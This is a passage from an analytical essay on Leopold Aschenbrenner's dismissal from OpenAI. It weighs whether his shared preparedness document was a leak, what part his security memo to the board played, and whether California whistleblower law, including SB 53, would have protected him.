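The four-year deadline in OpenAI's superalignment announcement fell in July 2027, inside the range in Aschenbrenner's document. The company wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and explained in a footnote that it had chosen this word over AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. AGI would presumably come first, so anyone who read the announcement could infer that OpenAI considered AGI by 2027 or 2028 a real possibility. Aschenbrenner knew the text well, since OpenAI listed him as a contributor.

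Leike went further later that month in an interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use it to work on superintelligence. Leike said that to meet the deadline, they would probably want to be mostly done with this automated researcher in three years, or by about July 2026. He also said that superintelligence might arrive in less than four years, in which case they would have to adapt the plan. The interview is the best public evidence for Aschenbrenner's side, because it appeared before he wrote the document and a leader of his team discussed roughly human-level AI on an even shorter schedule.

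But Leike attached a condition, "assuming the capabilities are there". If they weren't there, the project would take longer, and that would be fine because the problem would be less urgent. He was explaining when the safety work should be ready if AI advanced quickly, without predicting that it would.

In August 2023, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Leike a listener's question about whether four years was roughly when he expected AGI. Leike replied that nobody really knows. He said the team had picked four years as a "middle ground", an ambitious deadline it thought it could meet, and that it would ideally solve the problem far in advance of needing the solution. Anyone who took that literally would have guessed that OpenAI expected superintelligence some time after 2027, but would have learned little about when it expected AGI.

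A public research goal does not reveal an internal planning assumption, though it allows a decent guess. A team may choose a deadline because it is motivating, whereas a company that plans for AGI by a certain year may hire, raise money and order chips on that basis. In *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, the journalist Crouse (2023) read the announcement quite differently, as a prediction that human-like machine intelligence could arrive within ten years, with OpenAI wanting to be ready in four.

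Aschenbrenner also told Patel that this planning horizon was the sort of thing Altman "says publicly all the time". Altman often talks about the future of AI, but these public remarks were less specific. In March 2024, a few weeks before the firing, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when people would build AGI. According to Fridman's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman answered that he used to love speculating about this but now found the question badly formed, because people define AGI so differently. He expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, possibly somewhat sooner. In September 2025, in what Fortune (2025) called his boldest prediction yet, he said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people cannot. Altman may have been more specific elsewhere, but neither remark contains the date in the document, and both came after Aschenbrenner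 wrote it.

His other example was that "Jan" had mentioned the horizon on a podcast a couple of weeks earlier. The transcript may have got the name wrong. Patel's previous guest was John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, and the full title of that episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, includes "plan for 2027 AGI". If Aschenbrenner meant Schulman, a senior OpenAI figure was publicly discussing much the same date about a month after the company had fired someone over it. That would make it hard to believe that OpenAI considered the date a serious secret. It wouldn't show that the date was public in 2023, though, and Patel presumably chose the title.

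The AGI date was a weak secret at best, because it was already easy to make an informed guess about OpenAI's plans. The document may have confirmed that guess, which would have had some value.

### Was the remark about preparedness public?

The superalignment announcement included no timelines for preparedness. OpenAI set a date for a research result and mentioned its other work on misuse, disinformation and economic disruption without giving dates. It announced a separate preparedness team only in late October 2023, probably after Aschenbrenner had written the document.

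An outsider could have noticed that OpenAI had published no timelines for preparedness, but would have learned more by hearing from an employee that it had not set any. If the line meant that none had been set, it was the more confidential part and the more embarrassing, since it suggested that OpenAI expected AGI within about five years and had not decided when it needed to be ready.

Aschenbrenner's defenders have mostly ignored this. Aschenbrenner himself repeated the whole line to Patel but defended only the planning horizon. Transformer and Zvi left preparedness out of their summaries, which made it easier to conclude that OpenAI had objected to public information. Zvi wrote that planning for AGI in 2027–2028 was the superalignment team's "official public mission", but the team's published mission was to align superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI had not given a date for AGI.

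Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that a document about preparedness has to mention what is missing. But he could have left out what OpenAI had or hadn't decided, as he did with the cluster, and still asked what a company should do before AGI, and when.

### The written terms

The strictest standard for judging the sharing is the confidentiality terms Aschenbrenner worked under. OpenAI's 2023 terms do not seem to be public, but several former employees described such terms in statements that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in June 2024.

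Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that non-disclosure agreements would rule out any criticism of an AI lab based on what a person had seen inside it. The open letter of that month also criticized "broad confidentiality agreements", and 11 of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, said that under the agreements people signed on joining OpenAI, they had risked losing even vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had withdrawn that threat by then, but in 2023 it apparently still treated a breach, on paper, as one of the worst things an employee could do.

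Terms this broad usually cover most of what an employee learns at work and has not seen published, sensitive or not. If OpenAI's terms did, and if the line described the company's real plans, then sharing it was probably a breach. The AGI date might fall under an exception for public information, but the remark about preparedness would not. Aschenbrenner's belief that the document was harmless would not help him much. The redaction shows that he was careful, but also that he knew he was editing an internal document containing confidential material.

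The document would not have been a leak if Aschenbrenner had permission to share it. His manager might have approved it, or OpenAI might have let its safety researchers consult outsiders without asking each time. The three recipients might also have signed confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, as outside researchers who work with a company sometimes do. Aschenbrenner didn't mention any of this. Explicit approval or a signed agreement would have helped his case, so probably neither existed and he was relying on custom.

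### The custom of asking outsiders

Aschenbrenner says it was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time" to share safety ideas with outside researchers for feedback. If so, the company had in effect authorised what he did, whatever its contracts required. No other employee seems to have publicly confirmed or denied that the practice was normal. Aschenbrenner didn't say that the former colleagues who called his firing insane had shared similar documents.

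Still, the claim is plausible. In the superalignment announcement, OpenAI promised to share its results broadly and said that helping to make other companies' models safe was an important part of its job. It added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the wider machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. A team with that task would naturally show drafts to outsiders. Barnes also listed stricter enforcement of confidentiality policies among the informal ways AI labs can put pressure on critics. She was writing about labs in general, but stricter enforcement against critics implies that labs normally enforce these policies more loosely.

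The same announcement also gives some support to OpenAI's position. The company wrote that it planned to share more about its research roadmap in the future, so it had not given up control over when outsiders learned its plans.

Sharing information about computing capacity seems to have been outside the custom. The researchers who told Goldman about the disputed GPU remark said people had been taken aback that Aschenbrenner would share something so sensitive so casually. Whether or not he made the remark, they evidently thought such figures were off limits, and details of a future cluster are the same kind of information. At least in the document, Aschenbrenner did not disclose them.

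The custom Aschenbrenner describes was about safety ideas, which would cover most of a brainstorm about safety measures. But a statement that OpenAI was planning for AGI by a certain year and had no timelines for preparedness is closer to company information, and colleagues who sent out drafts "all the time" might have removed such a line first. If they did, he followed the custom except for a mistake on one line. But it is hard to see what he did wrong by the standards of his workplace if they routinely left such lines in.

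### The harm

There is no sign that sharing the document did any harm. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI learned of it only from the search of his files. Nobody has reported that the document reached a competitor, a journalist or a foreign government in the meantime.

OpenAI could object that a lucky outcome doesn't excuse the disclosure. Sensible employers judge a disclosure partly by its risk. Three people had access to a Google Doc, any of them could have copied it, and the company could not know where it might end up.

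Even so, the risk looks small. Rival companies had their own forecasts of AGI and would not have changed their plans because of OpenAI's. The line would not have helped anyone build or steal a model, so Achiam's warning that disclosures from AI labs can be dangerous hardly applies.

The date could have had some commercial value. Zvi pointed out that under OpenAI's terms at the time, the company would not have to share its profits with investors once it had AGI. An investor might therefore have cared which year OpenAI was planning for. This is the best reason to treat the date as more than gossip, but OpenAI is not known to have raised it, and nothing indicates that the recipients were investors.

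The remaining risk was embarrassment from a headline about OpenAI expecting AGI by 2028 without a timetable for being ready, particularly in a year when the company was asking the public to trust it on safety. Companies may reasonably want to keep such things private, but most people who heard that a researcher had been fired for leaking would have imagined something worse.

Sharing the document was probably a leak under a strict reading of typical confidentiality terms, but possibly not by OpenAI's usual practice. If it was a leak, its effects were trivial.

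### What would settle it

The document would resolve most of the uncertainty by showing whether the line described OpenAI's plans or Aschenbrenner's proposals. OpenAI's 2023 confidentiality policy would show whether staff needed approval to send drafts outside the company, and whether safety research had its own rules.

The most important evidence would probably be how OpenAI responded to other researchers who sent internal safety drafts to outsiders in 2023, and what those drafts contained about the company's plans. If several had shared similar lines and no one objected, the written policy would matter much less. Izmailov's case can't be used for comparison yet because nobody has said what he allegedly disclosed.

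Former colleagues could describe the custom without quoting any document. The three recipients could say more, because they have read the line in question and may never have signed anything with OpenAI. None of them seems to have spoken publicly.

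## Did the security memo lead to the dismissal?

OpenAI says the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him it would not have fired him without the security memo. Both statements could be literally true, although they seem to conflict.

Suppose OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for sharing the preparedness document, but would have given him just a warning if HR had not already warned him. The company could then tell reporters that a leak, not his concerns, had led to his departure. Whoever told him he was dismissed could also have said, accurately, that the earlier warning was why he was dismissed rather than warned again.

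### Trigger, necessary condition and contributing reason

The memo may have "led to" the dismissal in one sense and not in another:

- A trigger is the event that sets a process going.
- A necessary condition is anything without which the outcome would not have happened.
- A contributing reason is something the decision-makers counted in favour of their decision, even if they would have decided the same way without it.

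Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI found the preparedness document while going through his files, so although the document looks like the trigger for his dismissal, something else may have prompted the search. Perhaps OpenAI was looking for the source of another leak, which might also explain why it dismissed Izmailov at about the same time. Or perhaps the memo had made managers suspicious enough to search. If so, the memo led to the search, the warning increased the penalty for what the search found, and OpenAI's denial would be false on any ordinary reading.

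If Aschenbrenner reports the company's explanation correctly, he would not have been dismissed without the memo. But the same is true of the preparedness document and of OpenAI's decision to hire him, so this alone shows little. A driver who already has points on his licence may lose it over a second speeding offence, and few people would say he lost it for the first one. But if the police had given him the first points for reporting a broken traffic light, the ban would partly punish him for the report, even if he really was speeding later.

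Aschenbrenner wrote the preparedness document in about September 2023, and he has not said whether he shared it before or after HR warned him. If he shared it before, OpenAI treated it as a repeat offence even though nobody had warned him yet, and a warning can only change what someone does afterwards. OpenAI could answer that he was unforthcoming with the investigators, which happened after the warning either way.

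By Aschenbrenner's account, HR warned him only for sending the memo to the board. If that is right and managers counted the warning against him, the memo contributed to his dismissal, whether or not they thought of it that way. OpenAI could say that it considered his disciplinary record and ignored his opinions about security. That distinction would be fair if he had raised his concerns by, say, abusing a colleague, but it is weak if he was warned only for sending the memo.

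There are at least four versions of what happened:

| What may have happened | The memo's part in it | OpenAI's denial |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated leak inquiry turned up the document, and the earlier warning raised the penalty. | Necessary, and a contributing reason by way of the warning | Literally defensible, but misleading |
| Managers who resented the memo had his files searched. | Trigger | False |
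| Managers had come to distrust him for several reasons and used the document to remove him. | One reason among several, possibly a small one | Partly true at best |
| OpenAI fired him over the document and his answers to the investigators, and nobody linked this to the memo. | None | True |

The last version is true only if Aschenbrenner invented or badly misremembered the "firing and not a warning" remark. That seems fairly unlikely, partly because when Patel questioned him about the claim, he twice limited it to why he was fired rather than warned. Someone trying to look like a martyr would probably have let people think that OpenAI had fired him for the memo alone.

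An HR department might also say this without seeing any harm in it, since "you already have a warning" is a standard explanation for a harsh penalty. But Aschenbrenner did not name the speaker, no witness has come forward, and a company that had already involved a lawyer would usually avoid linking a dismissal to a complaint to the board. Someone probably told him something close to this, but small differences in the wording could matter a lot.

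### Which security incident?

According to The New York Times, the "major security incident" that prompted Aschenbrenner to go to the board was the early-2023 hack of OpenAI's internal messaging. Executives told staff about the hack that April.

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach", which is true on any timeline. Other outlets treated the sequence as cause and effect. Fortune (2024) reported that the breach led him to write to the board. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* went further, judging that OpenAI more likely fired him over the memo than over a leak. It relied on the Times story and the Patel interview, so it adds an opinion but no new evidence.

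The timing of the incident Aschenbrenner describes does not fit the hack well. He says it happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo as an employee, but OpenAI says it had dealt with the hack before he joined. The timing of his equity supports OpenAI's account. He was just short of his vesting cliff when OpenAI fired him in about early April 2024, and technology companies commonly set the cliff at one year, so he probably joined in the spring of 2023, after early April. He must have been there by early July, when OpenAI listed him as a contributor to the superalignment announcement. So he would have arrived at about the time his colleagues learned of the hack, or soon afterwards.

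Aschenbrenner told Patel that the incident "occurred" a few weeks after he wrote the memo. The simplest reading is that he meant an incident later than the hack, which OpenAI has never disclosed. But he may have first heard about the hack in those weeks and told the story loosely.

A footnote in the Patel transcript gives this reading some support. The words "major security incident" once had a link, but according to the footnote, the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote is undated and does not identify the item. If the link went to the Times story, which came out a month after the interview, the footnote directly contradicts the newspaper's identification. If it went to some other incident, the hack remains a possibility. Either way, nobody replaced it with a correct link, as one would expect if the real incident had never become public. The correction presumably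 came from Aschenbrenner, so it is not independent evidence.

The hack may still have contributed to the memo. SecurityWeek wrote that the hack set off discussions among the staff about how seriously OpenAI took security. A new employee who encountered those discussions might well have written a memo about security, then sent it to the board when something else went wrong. This is speculation, but it would make the Times, OpenAI and Aschenbrenner all roughly right about the dates.

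OpenAI's reply probably addressed the wrong event. The mistake may have started with the Times, which wrote that Aschenbrenner had alluded to the hack on a podcast, as CryptoSlate noted. Bourgeois was answering the Times, but she also gave the hack as her main example of how he had mischaracterised OpenAI's security, and he had told Patel only that there was an incident and that it worried him. OpenAI presumably knew what he had sent to the directors, so it was better placed than any reporter to notice the confusion.

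Which incident Aschenbrenner meant makes little difference to why OpenAI fired him, but it matters more to whether he had a good reason to go to the board. The directors already knew about the hack, so a complaint about that alone would have told them nothing new. Nobody has said whether they knew about a later incident. If managers had hidden one from them, his message would have revealed that as well as the weak security, and the managers' anger would be easier to understand. The only hint that they did is his secondhand remark that the board then "hassled" the leadership.

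### When the memo reached the board

Aschenbrenner has not named the directors who received the memo or said when he sent it. If he joined in the spring of 2023, he probably could not have written the memo, seen the incident and gone to the board before about June. He also said he wrote the memo in 2023, so sending it to the board much after January 2024 would not fit "a few weeks later". About two thirds of the period between June 2023 and January 2024 falls before the board removed Altman on 17 November.

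The likely recipients also suggest an earlier date. In November 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outside directors. Sutskever led Aschenbrenner's own team, so showing him the memo would hardly have counted as bypassing managers. That leaves the outside directors, whom Fortune (2023) listed as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A researcher worried about foreign espionage would naturally have thought of McCauley and Toner. Neither was on the next board, which began with D'Angelo, software executive Bret Taylor and economist Larry Summers.

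A date before November 2023 is therefore more likely, perhaps by two or three to one, but nothing in the record confirms it.

If the memo did reach the old board, Aschenbrenner had complained to people who soon afterwards voted to remove Altman as chief executive. The directors already thought that managers were keeping safety matters from them, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from *The Optimist*, a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022 Altman told them that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

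Those complaints show why managers might have disliked the memo, though they are about earlier events and so don't show that any director had it. A warning about poor security, sent straight to directors who already felt badly informed, would have strengthened the case against Altman. After Altman returned, managers might have remembered Aschenbrenner as someone who had helped the board, even if he hadn't known it was about to act. That would help explain the lawyer's question about what he had been up to in November.

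If he wrote to the new board, this explanation fails, but the gap between the memo and the dismissal would be shorter, possibly only two or three months.

By June 2024 OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. Silicon UK reported that his job was partly to help protect the company against cyberthreats. OpenAI by then wanted a director who knew about security, but this is weak evidence of how its managers felt about an uninvited memo in 2023.

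### The circumstantial evidence

The delay counts against the idea that managers fired Aschenbrenner out of anger at the memo. They were angry within days, by his account, and chose to have HR warn him. If he sent the memo to the old board, managers then waited at least four and a half months before firing him.

But OpenAI's management had reasons to wait. Before 17 November 2023, dismissing an employee for writing to the directors would have risked a conflict with them. From then until March 2024, lawyers were investigating Altman's removal, so it was a bad time to fire someone for sharing information with the board. Woo and Palazzolo reported the two dismissals within weeks of Altman's return to the board. The timing is suspicious, but it fits equally well with a leak inquiry that happened to find the document in March.

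Aschenbrenner said he was surprised to be fired because he had been promoted a few months earlier. The promotion makes poor performance an unlikely reason for the firing, though OpenAI never gave that reason. Its bearing on the memo's role depends on whether it came before or after the HR warning, which Aschenbrenner didn't specify. If it came after, the company evidently did not consider the memo disqualifying at the time, and something later must have changed its mind. If it came before, he lost the company's favour soon after going to the board. Sutskever's support for the promotion presumably counted for less after he had voted to remove Altman.

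The lawyer's questions are the best evidence that managers distrusted Aschenbrenner for reasons beyond the memo. Only one of the topics Aschenbrenner listed, the level of security AGI would need, overlapped much with the memo. The complaint about his policy conversations with outsiders also suggests that managers had other reasons to distrust him.

One former employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed themes of *Situational Awareness* in a talk at a company-wide meeting, so his views on AGI were no secret inside OpenAI. The lawyer may have asked about them to learn who outside the company had heard them, which is a reasonable question in a leak inquiry. This does not explain why the lawyer asked about November.

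Goldman also reported that some former colleagues suspected Aschenbrenner of preparing his essay and investment fund while still at OpenAI, because both appeared so soon after he left. If OpenAI shared this suspicion, it would have had an ordinary reason to ask about his loyalty. But the colleagues were speculating in hindsight, and the grounds Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him do not include this charge.

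Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the employee letter probably did not get him fired by itself. Leike kept his job after refusing, and OpenAI is not known to have pushed out Andrej Karpathy, the other senior holdout whom Aschenbrenner mentioned to Patel. No one has said whether Izmailov signed. The refusal could still have made the memo look worse, since a manager who saw both might have concluded that Aschenbrenner sided with the old board, even though he thought it should probably resign.

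Zvi found it suspicious that the dismissal came before Aschenbrenner's equity cliff. But OpenAI offered him the equity anyway, so it wasn't trying to save the money. Managers with doubts about an employee also have good reason to decide whether to keep them before a cliff arrives. The cliff may therefore explain why OpenAI acted in the spring of 2024, but it doesn't explain what the company's doubts were.

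The main alternative explanation is Aschenbrenner's lack of tact. OpenAI may simply have tired of a junior colleague who annoyed his superiors, as the anonymous comments to Goldman suggest. But his manner and his message are difficult to separate, because he said security was one of the subjects he had been annoying about, and many companies tolerate abrasive researchers when they like what those researchers are saying.

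The memo probably contributed to the dismissal through the warning. We can do little more than guess whether it also prompted the search. General distrust explains more of the circumstances than the memo alone does, particularly the questions about November and the whole team's loyalty. But managers are likely to distrust an employee who takes a complaint past them to the board, so the memo may also have caused much of that distrust.

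### Colleagues, books and testimony

No one else has publicly confirmed the HR warning or the remark about it. The few dozen former colleagues whom Aschenbrenner says he consulted heard about the firing at least partly from him, and he did not say that any of them were present for either the warning or the remark. For her 2025 profile, Goldman spoke to more than a dozen of his friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors. They told her a lot about his character, but she quoted none of them on the reasons for the dismissal.

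Sutskever and Leike probably know more about the firing than anyone outside management and HR. Zvi thought it highly plausible that the firing contributed to both men leaving OpenAI a few weeks later. Neither seems to have given it as a reason.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 was the best chance so far to hear from the directors. Sutskever, Brockman and Taylor were among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and Altman also testified. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that the jury watched parts of a video deposition by McCauley, who had sat on the board from 2018 until she resigned after Altman's return. So at least five of the six people who were directors in early November 2023 gave evidence, as did Taylor, who chaired the board that followed.

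Press coverage of the trial does not seem to mention the security memo. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, and a claim that OpenAI had punished an employee for informing its directors would have helped them. If they knew of it and left it out, they may have doubted they could prove it. But Musk's case gave them little reason to spend time on a personnel dispute, and Aschenbrenner has never said that Altman ordered the warning or the dismissal. The directors could have said under oath whether and when they received the memo, but apparently nobody asked them in open court.

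## Would whistleblower law have protected him?

Whistleblower law probably would not have protected Aschenbrenner, although his security memo came fairly close to qualifying. In April 2024, California protected employees who reported suspected breaches of the law to the government or to people with authority inside their company. Aschenbrenner sent the memo to directors, who very likely counted, but he was complaining about weak security, which was not clearly illegal. He sent the preparedness document to three outsiders, and California did not protect that kind of sharing.

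It is unclear whether either man brought a legal claim. Aschenbrenner did not mention one on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and in June 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz was still urging him to consult a lawyer. Companies often settle such disputes privately or take them to arbitration, so a claim could exist without a public record. Californians generally have three years to sue under the state's whistleblower statute, which would give Aschenbrenner until about April 2027. Nobody has said that Izmailov raised a concern, so there is nothing in his case to apply the law to.

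Aschenbrenner's account contains enough facts for a rough test of whether whistleblower law would have protected him. OpenAI would presumably contest some of them in court, but the test is most useful if they are all taken as true.

### California law in April 2024

California employers can normally dismiss people for almost any reason, so Aschenbrenner would not have won a case by proving that the preparedness document was harmless. He needed to have made a protected disclosure, which is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making.

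Under the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), an employee's report has to go to one of the following:

- a government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry
- a person with authority over the employee
- another employee with the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. The protection applies whether or not reporting such things is part of the employee's job.

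Section 1102.6 governs what each side has to prove. Justice Kruger (2022) explained it for the California Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*. Wallen Lawson managed a sales territory for the paint maker PPG. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade, so that the shop would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. Some months later PPG fired him for missing his performance goals, and a federal trial court rejected his claim because he could not show that the goals were a pretext.

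The Supreme Court held that Lawson did not have to show this. An employee has to prove that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, and can do so even if the employer also had genuine reasons. The employer then has a much heavier burden than the employee. It has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" if the employee had never complained.

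So OpenAI could be telling the truth about the preparedness document and still lose. If the memo was a protected disclosure, Aschenbrenner would only have to show that it contributed to the decision to fire him. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired him even without the memo.

### The memo to the board

Outside directors are not employees, so they would have to count as people with authority over Aschenbrenner. They very probably do, since the board could remove the chief executive. OpenAI might object that a single director cannot give a researcher orders, or that the directors sat on the nonprofit's board while one of its companies employed him. But the legislature wanted to encourage early reports to people who could stop wrongdoing, and a court would have little reason to exclude the directors.

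Patel's suggestion that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command would not help OpenAI much either, because Section 1102.5 does not require employees to tell a manager first. It also forbids employers from enforcing any rule that prevents a protected report to someone with authority.

The main obstacle to protection is that the memo may not have been about anything unlawful. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that California's general statute protects reports of legal violations but not reports of a serious danger to public health or safety. New York protects both. In his interview, Aschenbrenner described the danger as the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets by foreign actors. He did not name a law that OpenAI was breaking, and a company's carelessness with its own secrets is not necessarily an offence.

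Aschenbrenner would not have needed to be right about the law. In December 2025, the California Court of Appeal sided with an employee who had accused Green Thumb Produce of breaching the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The Act covers only differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and he did not think his pay had anything to do with those. He won because his belief had to be reasonable, not legally correct, according to Ettinger (2025), *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*. But the court also held that an employee cannot rely on a law that does not exist, according to JD Supra's *Wage Complaints in California*, and the Green Thumb employee had "some legal foundation for his suspicion".

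Aschenbrenner could suggest several possible legal foundations for a claim, but none has any public evidence behind it. If the poor security exposed customers' personal data, he might point to data protection law. If OpenAI had told customers or investors that its security was better than it was, he might point to the laws against deceiving them. The unidentified "major security incident" might also have been one that the company was required to report and didn't. He would also have to show that he had some such violation in mind when he wrote to the directors, and the memo would be the best evidence of that. If it contained only warnings about Chinese espionage and the national interest, it probably did not qualify.

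### The warning and the dismissal as separate acts

HR warned Aschenbrenner within days of the memo reaching the board, but OpenAI did not dismiss him until months later. He could have complained about the warning or the dismissal, and each raises different problems.

| | HR warning | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds OpenAI gave, by his account | Only that he had sent the memo to the board | The preparedness document, his answers to investigators, his policy conversations and the earlier warning |
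| Time since the memo reached the board | Days | Probably more than four months, or perhaps two or three if he sent it to the new board |
| Main difficulty, besides showing a breach of the law | Whether a warning is serious enough to sue over | How much the memo contributed |
| What he lost | Little at first | His job, and equity worth close to $1 million that he had nearly earned |

Aschenbrenner could easily prove why HR warned him, because by his account the memo was the only formal ground. He would have more trouble showing that the warning did him enough harm. California courts usually require an act that materially affects someone's employment, and a reprimand that is only kept on file may not. He was promoted a few months before he was fired. If the promotion came after the warning, the warning had evidently not harmed him much by then. It did serious harm only when OpenAI used it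 to decide the penalty for the preparedness document.

His best evidence on the dismissal is the alleged statement that it was "a firing and not a warning" because of the earlier warning. A jury that believed him would have evidence from OpenAI itself that the memo affected the outcome and that the company would otherwise have chosen a lighter penalty. The second point would be very damaging, because OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

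OpenAI could still deny any intent to retaliate, which Kruger noted an employee has to prove, and say it only applied its usual penalties to someone with a warning on file. But if HR gave the warning as punishment for a protected disclosure, a decision based on it was hardly independent of the disclosure.

California had also just made such cases easier to bring. The California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), usually called SB 497, created a presumption in the employee's favour when an employer retaliates within 90 days of a protected act, though the employer can rebut it with evidence. The presumption took effect on 1 January 2024 and is in the California Labor Code's *Section 98.6* (2024), which also covers whistleblowing under section 1102.5.

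The timing probably rules out the presumption for both the warning and the dismissal. Aschenbrenner more likely than not sent the memo to the board before November 2023, so HR would have warned him before the presumption existed, and new laws do not usually apply to earlier conduct. The presumption would cover a dismissal in the first week of April only if he sent the memo in the first days of January or later. His account barely allows for a date that late.

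Aschenbrenner says he raised security repeatedly, and a later complaint to a manager, in February 2024 for example, could count as a new disclosure and start another 90 days. That complaint would also need to allege a breach of the law, and he has given no dates. The presumption matters less in his case anyway, because he can testify that OpenAI told him why it fired him.

Section 1102.5 also applies when an employer punishes someone because it believes the person may later report a violation. It seems a stretch to argue that OpenAI feared Aschenbrenner would go to the authorities, even though the lawyer who questioned him asked whether the government should be involved in AGI. He had been telling people that AGI would become a government project, which is a prediction about policy and doesn't suggest that he was about to report a crime.

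### The same memo under SB 53

California has since passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is specifically for AI companies and took effect in January 2026. It would have improved Aschenbrenner's position considerably, though mostly indirectly.

The law directly protects "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, if they cause certain kinds of harm. LawAI thinks that most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but warns that a court could limit the term to staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Aschenbrenner worked on methods for controlling very capable AI, so he would have a good argument that he was covered under the broad reading and a decent one under the narrow reading.

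A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety without alleging that anyone has broken the law. This would seem to solve the memo's main problem. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

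- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Theft of a model by a foreign government is not on this list, so Aschenbrenner would have had to argue about what the thieves would do next. The memo might qualify if they could use the stolen model to make a biological weapon, especially as the definition covers risks from the way a company stores its models. Hacking under human direction would not be enough, however great the damage. Stolen algorithmic secrets would fit the definition even less well, because the thieves would first have to build a model with them. Aschenbrenner was also writing in 2023, when it would have been much harder to show that any existing model could give expert-level help with a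 biological weapon.

The indirect route looks better. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how they manage them. Breaking either rule violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it to the right person. If OpenAI had promised a standard of security in its framework, and Aschenbrenner had told a director that the company was falling short of it, he would have been reporting a suspected breach of the law. In 2023 he could complain only that managers called security their number one priority but did not spend the money.

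SB 53 protects reports to nearly the same recipients as the older law. Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A report to the directors would again be protected only if they counted as people with authority over the employee.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. Covered employees must also receive written notice of their rights each year, as FindLaw's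 copy of the statute shows.

With such a channel, Aschenbrenner could have got his concerns to the board without choosing the directors himself, and HR could not easily have objected to a route the law required OpenAI to provide. Anonymity would have been little use to him, because he had already shown the memo to colleagues and leaders, who would have recognised it. LawAI expects that companies will be able to identify many anonymous reporters, and notes that the law does not explicitly bar them from trying. A quarterly report might also have seemed slow to someone just alarmed by a security incident.

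Under SB 53, an employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but is legally protected from retaliation only with reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation or a qualifying danger. An employee who was sincere but mistaken about the size of a risk could use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under the law.

The maximum fine for retaliation also stayed at $10,000 per violation, although a company can be fined up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company like OpenAI. The prospect of a lawsuit is a better deterrent, since an employee can also recover damages and legal fees.

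### The document sent to three outsiders

Neither law would have protected Aschenbrenner for sharing the preparedness document, because of who received it. He described the three recipients as external researchers. They had no authority over him, did not work for OpenAI and, as far as anyone knows, did not work for a government agency.

The claim would still fail if he had sent the document to different recipients. He sent it to get comments on his ideas about preparing for AGI, and he has never suggested that it reported a breach of the law or an imminent catastrophe. Even the line about OpenAI having no timelines for preparedness described, at worst, a company that had not planned far enough ahead. Section 1102.5 also lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. A vague AGI date may well not be a trade secret, but OpenAI could defeat the claim without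 proving that it was.

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, discussed this kind of sharing in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three other researchers for allegedly giving information to an outside safety group. In comments quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He added that this did not make the firings right or acceptable, and he withheld judgment on them until more was known.

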